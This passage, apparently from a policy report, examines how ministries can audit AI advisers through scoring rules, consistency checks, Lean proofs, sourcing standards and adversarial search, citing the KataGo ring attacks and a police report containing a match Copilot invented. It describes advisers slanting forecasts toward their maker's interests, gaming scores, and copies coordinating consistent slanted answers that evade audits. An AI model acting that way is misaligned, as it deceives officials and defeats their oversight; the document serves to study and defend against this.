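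For the ambulances, each share could pay £1 if the ministry meets its target. The ministry offers one share at 1p, another at 2p, and so on up to £1. If an expert recommends hiring crews, which has a 50% chance of meeting the target, she will buy the first 50 shares for £12.75 and expect £25 back, a profit of £12.25. If she recommends the software, she will buy only 25 shares and expect a profit of £3. She expects to earn the most by recommending the better option, and the number of shares she buys shows how likely she thinks it is to work. An AI adviser has no use for the money, but its maker could train it on a reward calculated in the same way.

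The method assumes that the ministry can put a number on every outcome. That is easy with one target for ambulances, but much harder when a government must weigh a hostage's freedom against a trade deal. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants, or her ability to report it honestly. The method also gives the expert no incentive to be truthful about anything except the expected value of the option it recommends. Boeken and colleagues show that the minister can add a small bonus for accuracy, but only if she knows the minimum difference in value between any two options and keeps the bonus below it.

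Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the expert wants only its payment. An adviser that wants its maker to win a contract may care more about that than about its score. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, Boutilier's solution is to compensate these experts when the decision goes against their interests, and it covers only events that the decision doesn't affect. To set the right compensation, a ministry would need to know what its adviser wanted, and an adviser with a hidden loyalty would not disclose that.

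### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts prevent what they predict. In a simple model by Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever its adviser puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% prevents the wave and a forecast of 10% allows it, so every forecast is wrong. But the adviser can be right by giving two conditional forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision, but could fail if people stayed at home because they had read it.

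Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors read it before deciding whether to take their money out. If the published probability is p, the real one becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

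Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because publishing any one of them makes the real chance of a bank run match it. If the adviser publishes 10%, its expected Brier score is 0.09. An adviser that chose forecasts only to improve its score would instead announce that a run is certain, which would frighten enough depositors to raise the real chance to 94.6% and improve the expected score to 0.054.

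Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate in some cases. They assume that the adviser knows how its forecasts influence events and uses this to improve its score. For yes-or-no events, a special rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as anyone likes, provided there is a limit to the adviser's influence. For three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. Accuracy isn't always enough, since a 90% forecast of the bank run is accurate but much worse to publish than a 10% forecast.

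Conditional forecasts avoid the problem when a forecast can affect the outcome only through the decision, but then the adviser can again gain by making an option look worse than it is. Hudson proposes having two advisers compete, with each scored relative to the other. If both steer the ministry towards the easily predicted software, their scores improve equally and neither gains. The ministry believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one adviser gives hiring a 20% chance and the other an honest 50%, the ministry hires crews, and the dishonest adviser's expected score is 0.09 worse than the honest one's.

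Hudson's proof assumes that both advisers have the same information. His experiments used a toy simulation with eight possible actions, in which competition stopped models from learning to steer the choice. Two copies of one model could still make the same option look worse than it is if both were optimizing for something other than a good score.

### Advisers that don't care about their score

The adviser has an incentive to tell the lies in these examples only if its maker trained it on its score, or if it aims for a high score for some other reason. Models trained on their scores can learn to lie. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found that simulated agents developed manipulation similar to what Othman and Sandholm had predicted. But an ordinary language model won't change just because an official records its Brier score. The official could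 still accidentally create an incentive to lie if the maker trains the next version on those scores, or if the ministry always renews the contract of the adviser with the best record.

Measurement remains a separate problem even if the adviser is indifferent to its score. An adviser might underrate hiring because its information is out of date, or because its maker sells dispatch software. In both cases the ministry buys the software and never discovers the error. Giving the adviser a share in the results doesn't help, because a decent result from the software doesn't show that hiring would have been worse.

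Random choice helps by producing results for options the adviser rejected, but slowly. A ministry that chose at random 5% of the time would try about five rejected options in 100 decisions. If the adviser had given each of those five a 20% chance of success, and the ministry investigated when three or more succeeded, it would wrongly suspect an accurate adviser about 6% of the time. If the true chances were 50%, it would catch the error only half the time.

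Officials may also want to know whether they or the adviser have better judgment, even though they see results only for the options they choose. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this as a contest between a government and an opposition, where one side knows everything the other does and more. If both sides name their choices simultaneously, a scoring test can eventually identify the better-informed one. No such test exists in general if one side responds to the other's choice, but one does exist for the simpler decision of whether to accept or reject a risky project, as long as the adviser speaks first.

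However, both sides in Babichenko's model care only about winning. When there are two options, any scoring test that identifies the better-informed side leaves the public with at most half the benefit of the best decisions, and the government could get that much by tossing a coin. A ministry that compares its officials with the adviser should therefore not base their promotions on the result.

### How well AI predicts the effects of a choice

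Both kinds of problem would matter less if officials had good evidence that AI advisers can predict a decision's effects, but that evidence is thin. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. By late 2026, the institute's experts thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, and would not say whether they were better than an average smart person. The institute expects to have a better measure within months.

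The answers to conditional questions are also easy to misread. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after some great shock, which could also cause the damage. The answer was a sensible forecast of what would accompany a pause, but a policymaker could mistake it for evidence that the pause itself would make disaster far more likely.

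FutureSearch sells forecasts designed to avoid this mix-up. It tells the model to imagine advising someone about to decide, and to predict the result of each choice separately. It says the method needs one specific person who supplies the context, will decide soon, and can't easily reverse the decision. A minister about to sign a large contract might qualify, but a parliament debating a law for two years would not. FutureSearch judges the method by reading the model's reasoning, which is weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

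Testing a causal forecast properly requires seeing what happens both with and without the change, which is possible in a game. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's work with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players play the first 60 turns, and a model receives a written report on the state of the game. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold or making it a republic, and let both versions continue. The model has to predict, for example, whether that civilisation's treasury will exceed a certain amount 30 turns later. Its forecasts for both versions can be graded against what happens in each.

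In small pilots, all nine models forecast slightly better on average when told about the change. But when a civilisation became a republic, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.360, compared with 0.169 at baseline and worse than if it had always answered 50%. Its score was 0.165 when the added condition changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations, and the models are now old. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, so skill at the game may not carry over to a rival government that adapts.

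Greater general ability may not fix every weakness. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked about 30 models to forecast unlabelled figures that grew at an increasing rate and might then reverse. In simulated epidemics that a public-health measure eventually brought under control, more capable models made worse forecasts because they predicted more growth. They also did worse on real figures for Covid, house prices and hyperinflation. When the country and start date were named, more capable models made better Covid forecasts than less capable ones, but identifying the subject did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's answer on Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

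This matters for policy advice because a successful policy often breaks a trend. The weakness also disappeared when Merrill and colleagues scored the same forecasts as answers to yes-or-no questions. Officials should therefore also ask the adviser for a range, such as the number of cases it estimates has only a 10% chance of being exceeded, and score it.

### Predictions to attach to each recommendation

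Officials usually can't try the rejected option, but they can grade predictions about things its outcome depends on. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on their predictions of observable stand-ins for each option's consequences. Because the score no longer depends on the decision, the decision maker can take the best option every time.

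A ministry could require about five such predictions with every major recommendation, including at least two about the main alternative. If the adviser recommends the dispatch software, it might predict when the software will be installed, how many calls it will misdirect in the first month, and how far waiting times will fall by October. If it claims that hiring would fail because too few paramedics would apply, officials can ask it to predict how many paramedics will qualify this year and how many vacancies a neighbouring region will fill. They will learn both numbers even if they hire no one. They should keep the predictions private if publishing them could affect the results.

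The same method would have helped the finance minister whose adviser gave one line to the risk of depending on a single supplier. If another department was already moving to the competing system, her officials could have asked the adviser to forecast how late and how far over budget that move would be. An adviser that exaggerated the dangers of switching would have had to give either a false forecast, which officials could check against the outcome, or an accurate one that weakened its case against switching.

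An adviser could still get all of these predictions right and slant the conclusion it draws from them. It might correctly predict that 300 paramedics will qualify, then claim that hiring would need 500. Officials can ask how it arrived at 500 and check that figure against past hiring drives. But if a superhuman adviser bases the figure on a model of staffing that none of them understands, they can score its prediction of how many paramedics will qualify but can't judge whether hiring would need 500.

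## Chess and Go programs and the errors people can still find in a stronger player

An official who can't judge whether an adviser is right that a hiring drive would need 500 paramedics can still notice if it tells her colleague the same drive would need 350. People have practised this kind of audit on board game programs, which have long been far stronger than any human.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a method in which the auditor finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the program's answers are related that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, although the auditor may not know which.

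They tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Nobody can say whether 0.3 is the right rating for a complicated position. But if White and Black swap positions, and the turn to move swaps with them, the rating should stay the same. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move. Fluri and colleagues tested four such rules:

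| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

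Large errors were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended.

Testing positions at random finds errors like these slowly. Fluri and colleagues also used a guided search, which kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger. Against a stronger setting of Leela, random search found jumps of more than 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, and three runs of the guided search found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. Giving Leela eight times as much look-ahead reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

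### Go programs that lose to weak play

A computer search found a weakness that makes a top Go program lose whole games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's neural network about any position. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It then won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could easily beat the new program.

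It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the games. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

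Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weakness. But its developer, lightvector, had seen signs of it. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, lightvector recalls testing other Go programs when the problem with ring-shaped groups first came up, around 2020 or 2021, and finding that they shared it. A ministry that buys a second adviser from a rival company should therefore be careful about treating agreement between the two as confirmation, because systems trained in similar ways can have the same weakness.

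The weakness has also been hard to remove. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: more of the same training, nine alternating rounds of attack and repair, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. One of them won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

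The repairs did make attacks require more computing power. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. When the defender examined 4,096, the attacker won only 4%, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. But another attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of its games when the defender searched far more deeply.

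These attackers had a frozen copy of the program to practise on and a clear result at the end of each game. Policy advice has no such result, but auditors could instead measure how much the adviser's answers contradict each other, as the guided chess search did with a chess program. A program could reword linked questions thousands of times, keep the versions that produced the largest contradictions, and show the worst cases to officials. The ministry's contract would have to give it a frozen copy of the adviser and the right to question that copy thousands of times.

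### Contradictory forecasts about one contract

Rules apply to forecasts too. The chances that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely to happen by December than by September.

Suppose a finance ministry is deciding whether to renew a software contract with the adviser's maker. The minister asks for the chance of an outage lasting more than a day by the end of December, and the adviser says 5%. In a separate conversation, an official who plans staff rotas asks for the chance of no such outage by the end of December, and the adviser says 80%. A third official asks for the chance of such an outage by the end of September, and the adviser says 12%.

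The first two answers should add up to 100% but add up to only 85%. The first and third make an outage less likely by the later date than by the earlier one, which is impossible. The second and third are compatible, because an 80% chance of no outage leaves a 20% chance of one by December. The auditors should therefore investigate the minister's answer, and they can work this out without knowing anything about software.

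They can measure the contradiction by treating the forecasts as betting odds. A gambler could buy a ticket that pays £1 if there is an outage for 5p, and one that pays £1 if there isn't for 80p. He would spend 85p and be certain to collect £1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is free of contradictions exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use a computer to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. This method also catches contradictions that appear only when three or more answers are combined.

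Recommendations can contradict one another as well. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing AI models with a rule economists use to check whether a shopper's choices fit any fixed set of preferences.

Suppose an ambulance crew and a vehicle each cost £100,000, and the adviser recommends 60 crews and 20 vehicles over 40 of each, when either option costs £8 million. Then the price of vehicles doubles, and the adviser recommends 40 of each for £12 million, although 60 crews and 20 vehicles would cost £10 million. If the ministry's needs haven't changed, no fixed set of priorities can justify both recommendations.

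### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The early results on forecasts are now dated. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested later models against ten consistency rules and compared the results with the models' Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy. Models that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure.

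The most informative rule was that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.69 to 0.92. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was about 0.6 on questions from forecasting sites but slightly negative on questions drawn from news articles. An auditor who checks only the second rule may therefore learn little about accuracy.

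More recently, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 versions, for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts the next day. The profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies in a model's answers was about 100 times as large for the worst model as for the best. The rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

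Auditors can run these checks immediately on forecasts for 2040, whereas scoring the forecasts against outcomes would take years. However, Paleka and colleagues found that correcting a model's contradictions did not reliably make it more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues had a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. The language model removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the job removed 80% to 90% of the contradictions and improved the score by 9%.

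Training a forecaster on outcomes can also reduce some kinds of contradiction while making others worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that this training reduced contradictions by 15% overall, but made contradictions between forecasts for an event and for its opposite 46% worse. If the adviser's maker adds a step that removes contradictions from its forecasts, the ministry should ask to see the forecasts from before that step.

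### Questioning copies that can't compare answers

Auditors are likely to find more contradictions if they ask related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models linked forecasting questions, either in separate chats or all in one. In separate chats, the models contradicted themselves in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same effect with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose contradictions nearly disappeared when it got all 14 questions at once.

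A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. If the rota official had asked her question in the minister's conversation, the adviser could have seen its 5% and answered 95%. A separate copy can't see what the minister was told, so it could protect a slanted answer only by guessing that another copy had given one and how far it was slanted. The researchers in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* used this to get isolated copies of Agent-4 to contradict one another.

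The ministry should start a new session for each question, turn off the adviser's memory, and block access to shared files and records of earlier answers. It should give every copy the same documents, because two honest forecasters with different information will disagree. Kotawala (2026) studies systems that combine several calls to a model and gives an example in which four probabilities add up to 250% instead of 100%.

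Auditors also need to word their questions carefully. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, could increase contradictions tenfold. Andrews also advises keeping the model's role the same within a set of questions, since answers in different roles may not have to agree. An auditor checking for slant can keep the adviser's role fixed and change only who is asking, because the chance of an outage doesn't depend on whether a minister or a rota planner asks.

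Honest models often contradict themselves in separate chats, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of dishonesty. Auditors can learn more from whether many contradictions lean the same way. Suppose they ask 20 pairs of linked questions about the products of the AI's maker, with one question in each pair sent from the minister's office and the other by a junior official. If the contradictions are accidental, the minister's office will get the answer more favourable to the maker in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time.

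### Slanted answers that fit together

The answers can also be consistent with each other and still all be slanted. Andrews points out that a model can pass every test of this kind and still have terrible beliefs or aims. Suppose the adviser believes that the chance of an outage is 12% by September and 20% by December, but divides its estimate of any risk to its maker's contracts by four. It will tell the officials 3% and 5%, and give a 95% chance of no outage by December. Copies of the adviser can agree on these figures without shared memory, because they had the same training and can all follow the same rule.

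Auditors can make such a rule harder to apply by hiding what a question is about. They might describe the software without naming the supplier. Or they might ask separately about the data centre, the network and the backup system, then work out the overall risk themselves. If those answers imply a 20% risk, the auditors need an explanation for the adviser's estimate of 5%. But a more capable adviser would be better at recognising its maker's product from a description.

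Memory also makes an adviser harder to audit. Officials will want it to remember last month's discussion, but an adviser that remembers what it said can keep a false account consistent. Auditors can question copies without that memory, but those copies may behave differently from the one that has worked with the minister for a year.

Some contradictions also don't indicate an error, and better models could still produce them, because forecasts can influence what they predict. Fluri and colleagues note that their checks don't account for this. In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be accurate if published, so two honest copies could give different answers.

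As advisers improve, auditors will probably find fewer contradictions of any kind. In chess, more look-ahead made contradictions rarer, and guided search became more important for finding those that remained. But guided search can find only answers that conflict. If a superhuman adviser understated every risk to its maker by a factor of four, even when auditors disguised the question, its answers would be consistent, and the ministry could detect the error only by waiting and counting the outages that occurred.

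## Machine-checked proofs, a police report and reasoning that officials can check

Officials might not have to wait for the outages if the adviser showed how it reached its estimate, in steps they could check. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs that leading experts could not fully follow, and some of the experts accepted them anyway because a computer program had checked every step.

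### How Lean checks a proof

The program is Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a prover could write:

1. Call the numbers 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers.
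2. Their sum is 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. m + n is a whole number, so the sum is even.

If the second line contained 2(m − n), the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel checks only the steps, so it doesn't matter whether the proof comes from a professor or from an AI system trying to deceive her. A proof that passes establishes its statement even if nobody reads it, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) points out.

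That matters because some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and about 14 million lines. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 16 months to read it all.

Auditors still have to rule out a few tricks. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add a convenient axiom, but one command lists every axiom a theorem relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) reports that this command found only Lean's three standard axioms behind its main results. An auditor can run the same command without understanding the proof.

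### What five physicists still had to judge

Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that a proof can pass while relying on a condition that nothing satisfies, or while proving something weaker than its author intended. For example, "In any hospital with more than 500 nurses and fewer than 400, nobody waits over four hours" is true because no such hospital exists. If the two conditions were 80 pages apart, an official could easily miss the contradiction.

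OpenAI announced on 26 October that one of its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that a set of equations central to particle physics is mathematically well defined. Outside experts still had to check that the roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, which took five physicists about two weeks, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They accepted the result but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

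An audit like this can be much shorter than the proof. For another OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements for a reader to check, compared with 249 pages of mathematics.

But even a short statement can cause an argument. The committee judged that the proof settles the existence half of a Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved, unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't resolve this because Woit and the committee disagree about what the problem asks for, not about any step in the proof.

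Readers of OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) also need to read the theorem's statement closely. The proof shows that the speed of a fluid can grow without limit in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow this version of the problem, but an engineer who wanted to know about a fluid with no outside force acting on it would need a different theorem.

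Lean also doesn't guarantee that the explanation published with a theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original equals 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

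Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work, where some Lean results are weaker than the matching claims in the paper and use different arguments. They don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A minister could run into the same problem if her adviser recommended a sound policy but gave bad reasons for it. The policy would work, and she might then apply the bad reasons to her next decision.

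### A proof about benefit payments

Some government rules are precise enough for Lean. Suppose a welfare ministry wants its adviser to redesign a benefit that has 400 rules about income, rent and children. Before the adviser starts, the auditors write one requirement in Lean: nobody who earns an extra pound may lose more than 70p of it. The adviser then has to supply the new rules and a proof that they meet the requirement. Officials still read the requirement and confirm that the payment software uses the same rules, but they don't have to trace how the rules interact.

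This would still work with a superhuman adviser. The adviser might find cleverer rules than any official could, but those rules would have to pass the same kernel's checks. The weak point is the requirement, which the adviser could meet by paying nobody. The auditors would have to add a minimum payment, then think about what else they had taken for granted. A more capable adviser would be better at finding whatever they had forgotten.

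A proof also can't show how many people will claim the benefit or whether 70p is a sensible limit. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), a physics paper whose mathematics was checked in Lean, makes a similar point, that a great deal can go wrong in physics even when the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

### The match that never took place

Most claims in a government brief are much simpler than that, and anyone could check them. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a report on the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on the safety of sports events. The club's fans were due to visit the city for a match against Aston Villa on 6 November. The report stated that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had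 made that match up.

Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, listed this among eight inaccuracies in the report. Cooke was then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. Most of the others concerned disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
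| The Dutch police response involved 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had used 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The invented match did not cause the original ban. The advisory group recommended on 16 October that away fans get no tickets, and the match first appeared in the report for its meeting on 24 October, when it was supposed to consider the question afresh. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that a police letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the recommendation, contained information from an AI search.

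Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not gone through the force's intelligence staff, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing it. The advisory group did not challenge the account of Amsterdam, even though the events were on public record. The chief constable twice told MPs that the false match had not come from AI, then corrected himself in a letter on 12 January. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, but that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence".

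The force's deeper mistake was human confirmation bias, which Cooke concluded had led it to overstate the Maccabi fans' part in the violence. He found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation, and the police also had real intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. An invented match probably attracted less suspicion because the force already believed the visitors were unusually dangerous. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

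A small random check would probably have exposed the report. If it contained 60 factual claims and eight were wrong, someone who looked up ten at random would have had a 79% chance of picking at least one wrong claim. At five minutes a claim, that would have taken under an hour. But if an adviser had slanted just one claim in 60, the same check would have had only a 17% chance of finding it. For a high-stakes decision, officials should check all 60, which would take five hours. A reference beside each claim isn't enough, because AI systems can invent references too. An official should open each source, find the passage and put her name beside the claim.

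### One recommendation under the American analytic standards

Sourced facts are only part of a recommendation. American intelligence agencies have rules for the rest in Intelligence Community Directive 203. They adopted these standards in 2007, after the 11 September attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2015, requires analysts to:

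- describe their sources and how reliable they are
- separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong
- state how likely events are, using fixed terms ("likely" means 55–80%)
- assess plausible alternatives
- identify what evidence would change their conclusions
- explain any change from earlier advice.

The directive was written for people, but a ministry could ask an AI adviser for the same things, along with any calculation in a form that officials can rerun. Take the finance minister's question about whether to switch to a competing software system. The adviser recommends renewing the current contract for three years:

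| Part of the advice | What the adviser writes | What an official can verify | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The current supplier charges £12 million for three years, and the rival £9 million | Both written quotes | Whether the rival will keep to its price |
| Calculation | Moving costs £5 million, so switching costs £14 million in total | The sum | Whether three years is the right period |
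| Assumption | £5 million is the average cost of four earlier moves; at £3 million the two options would cost the same | The four bills, the average and the £3 million | Whether those four moves are fair comparisons |
| Likelihood | A move is likely (70%) to run into budget season | Nothing, unless the ministry moves | The 70% |
| Alternative | Renew for one year at £4.5 million, then decide | Whether the supplier offers this | Whether there is a better option that the adviser left out |
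| What would change the advice | Another department completes its move next spring for under £3 million | The final bill | Whether that move is similar enough |

An official could verify everything in the third column in an afternoon, and the advice could still be slanted. The adviser made renewal look cheaper just by choosing to compare costs over three years. Over six years at the same prices, renewing would cost £24 million and switching £23 million. If the current supplier raised its price by a quarter after three years, renewing would cost £27 million. The adviser could also have found nine earlier moves and averaged only the four most expensive.

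The table makes these choices easier to question. An official can ask for the same sum over six years, or for the full list of earlier moves and the rule for choosing among them, without knowing anything about software. She is much less likely to think to ask if the adviser gives her only two fluent pages and a conclusion.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that agencies should extend the standards to AI by recording the data a model used, the prompts and the reason for choosing that model. These records would help an auditor reconstruct what happened. But if she only reruns the prompt and gets the same answer, she is still relying on the adviser's word. The piece also warns that the standards can turn into a bureaucratic performance. That risk is serious with an adviser that can fill in every row of the table in seconds, whether or not it has good reasons.

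### When explanations make people check

Giving reasons for advice doesn't necessarily make officials check it more carefully. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Liu and Gao note that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

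Vasconcelos and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit to a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard, showing them the AI's route made them less likely to accept a wrong answer, since following a route is easier than finding one. In easy mazes, seeing the route made little difference. Participants also relied on the AI less when they had more money at stake.

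Much of the contract table is hard to produce but easy to check. Finding four comparable moves would take weeks, but comparing the four bills with the adviser's figures would take only minutes. The 70% chance of running into budget season is harder to check. An explanation of it might be several persuasive paragraphs that an official could evaluate only by repeating the analysis, so the ministry may do better to leave them out and label the number as a judgement.

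Officials may want to give some of this checking to another AI system, but Liu and Gao found that such systems can also accept false information too readily. They asked eleven model configurations to look for security flaws in software code and supplied notes that were sometimes false. When a note falsely said that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models caught fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely saying that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, often because the models looked for the check and found it.

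Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having them verify each note separately, and then showing them which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance. A ministry should therefore start by checking the adviser's reassurances, such as that the security review found no problems.

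In a small early trial by Liu and Gao, a checklist also made one model less accurate. The model judged 10 of 30 pairs of code samples correctly without help, but only five or six when it had to work through a list of points, because finishing the list made it more willing to call the code safe. Officials could easily respond to a completed table in the same way.

### Training an adviser to write for weaker readers

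The adviser's maker can also train it to give reasons that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, learned to judge whether they were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover in some rounds for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with wrong ones. They then trained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the cycle.

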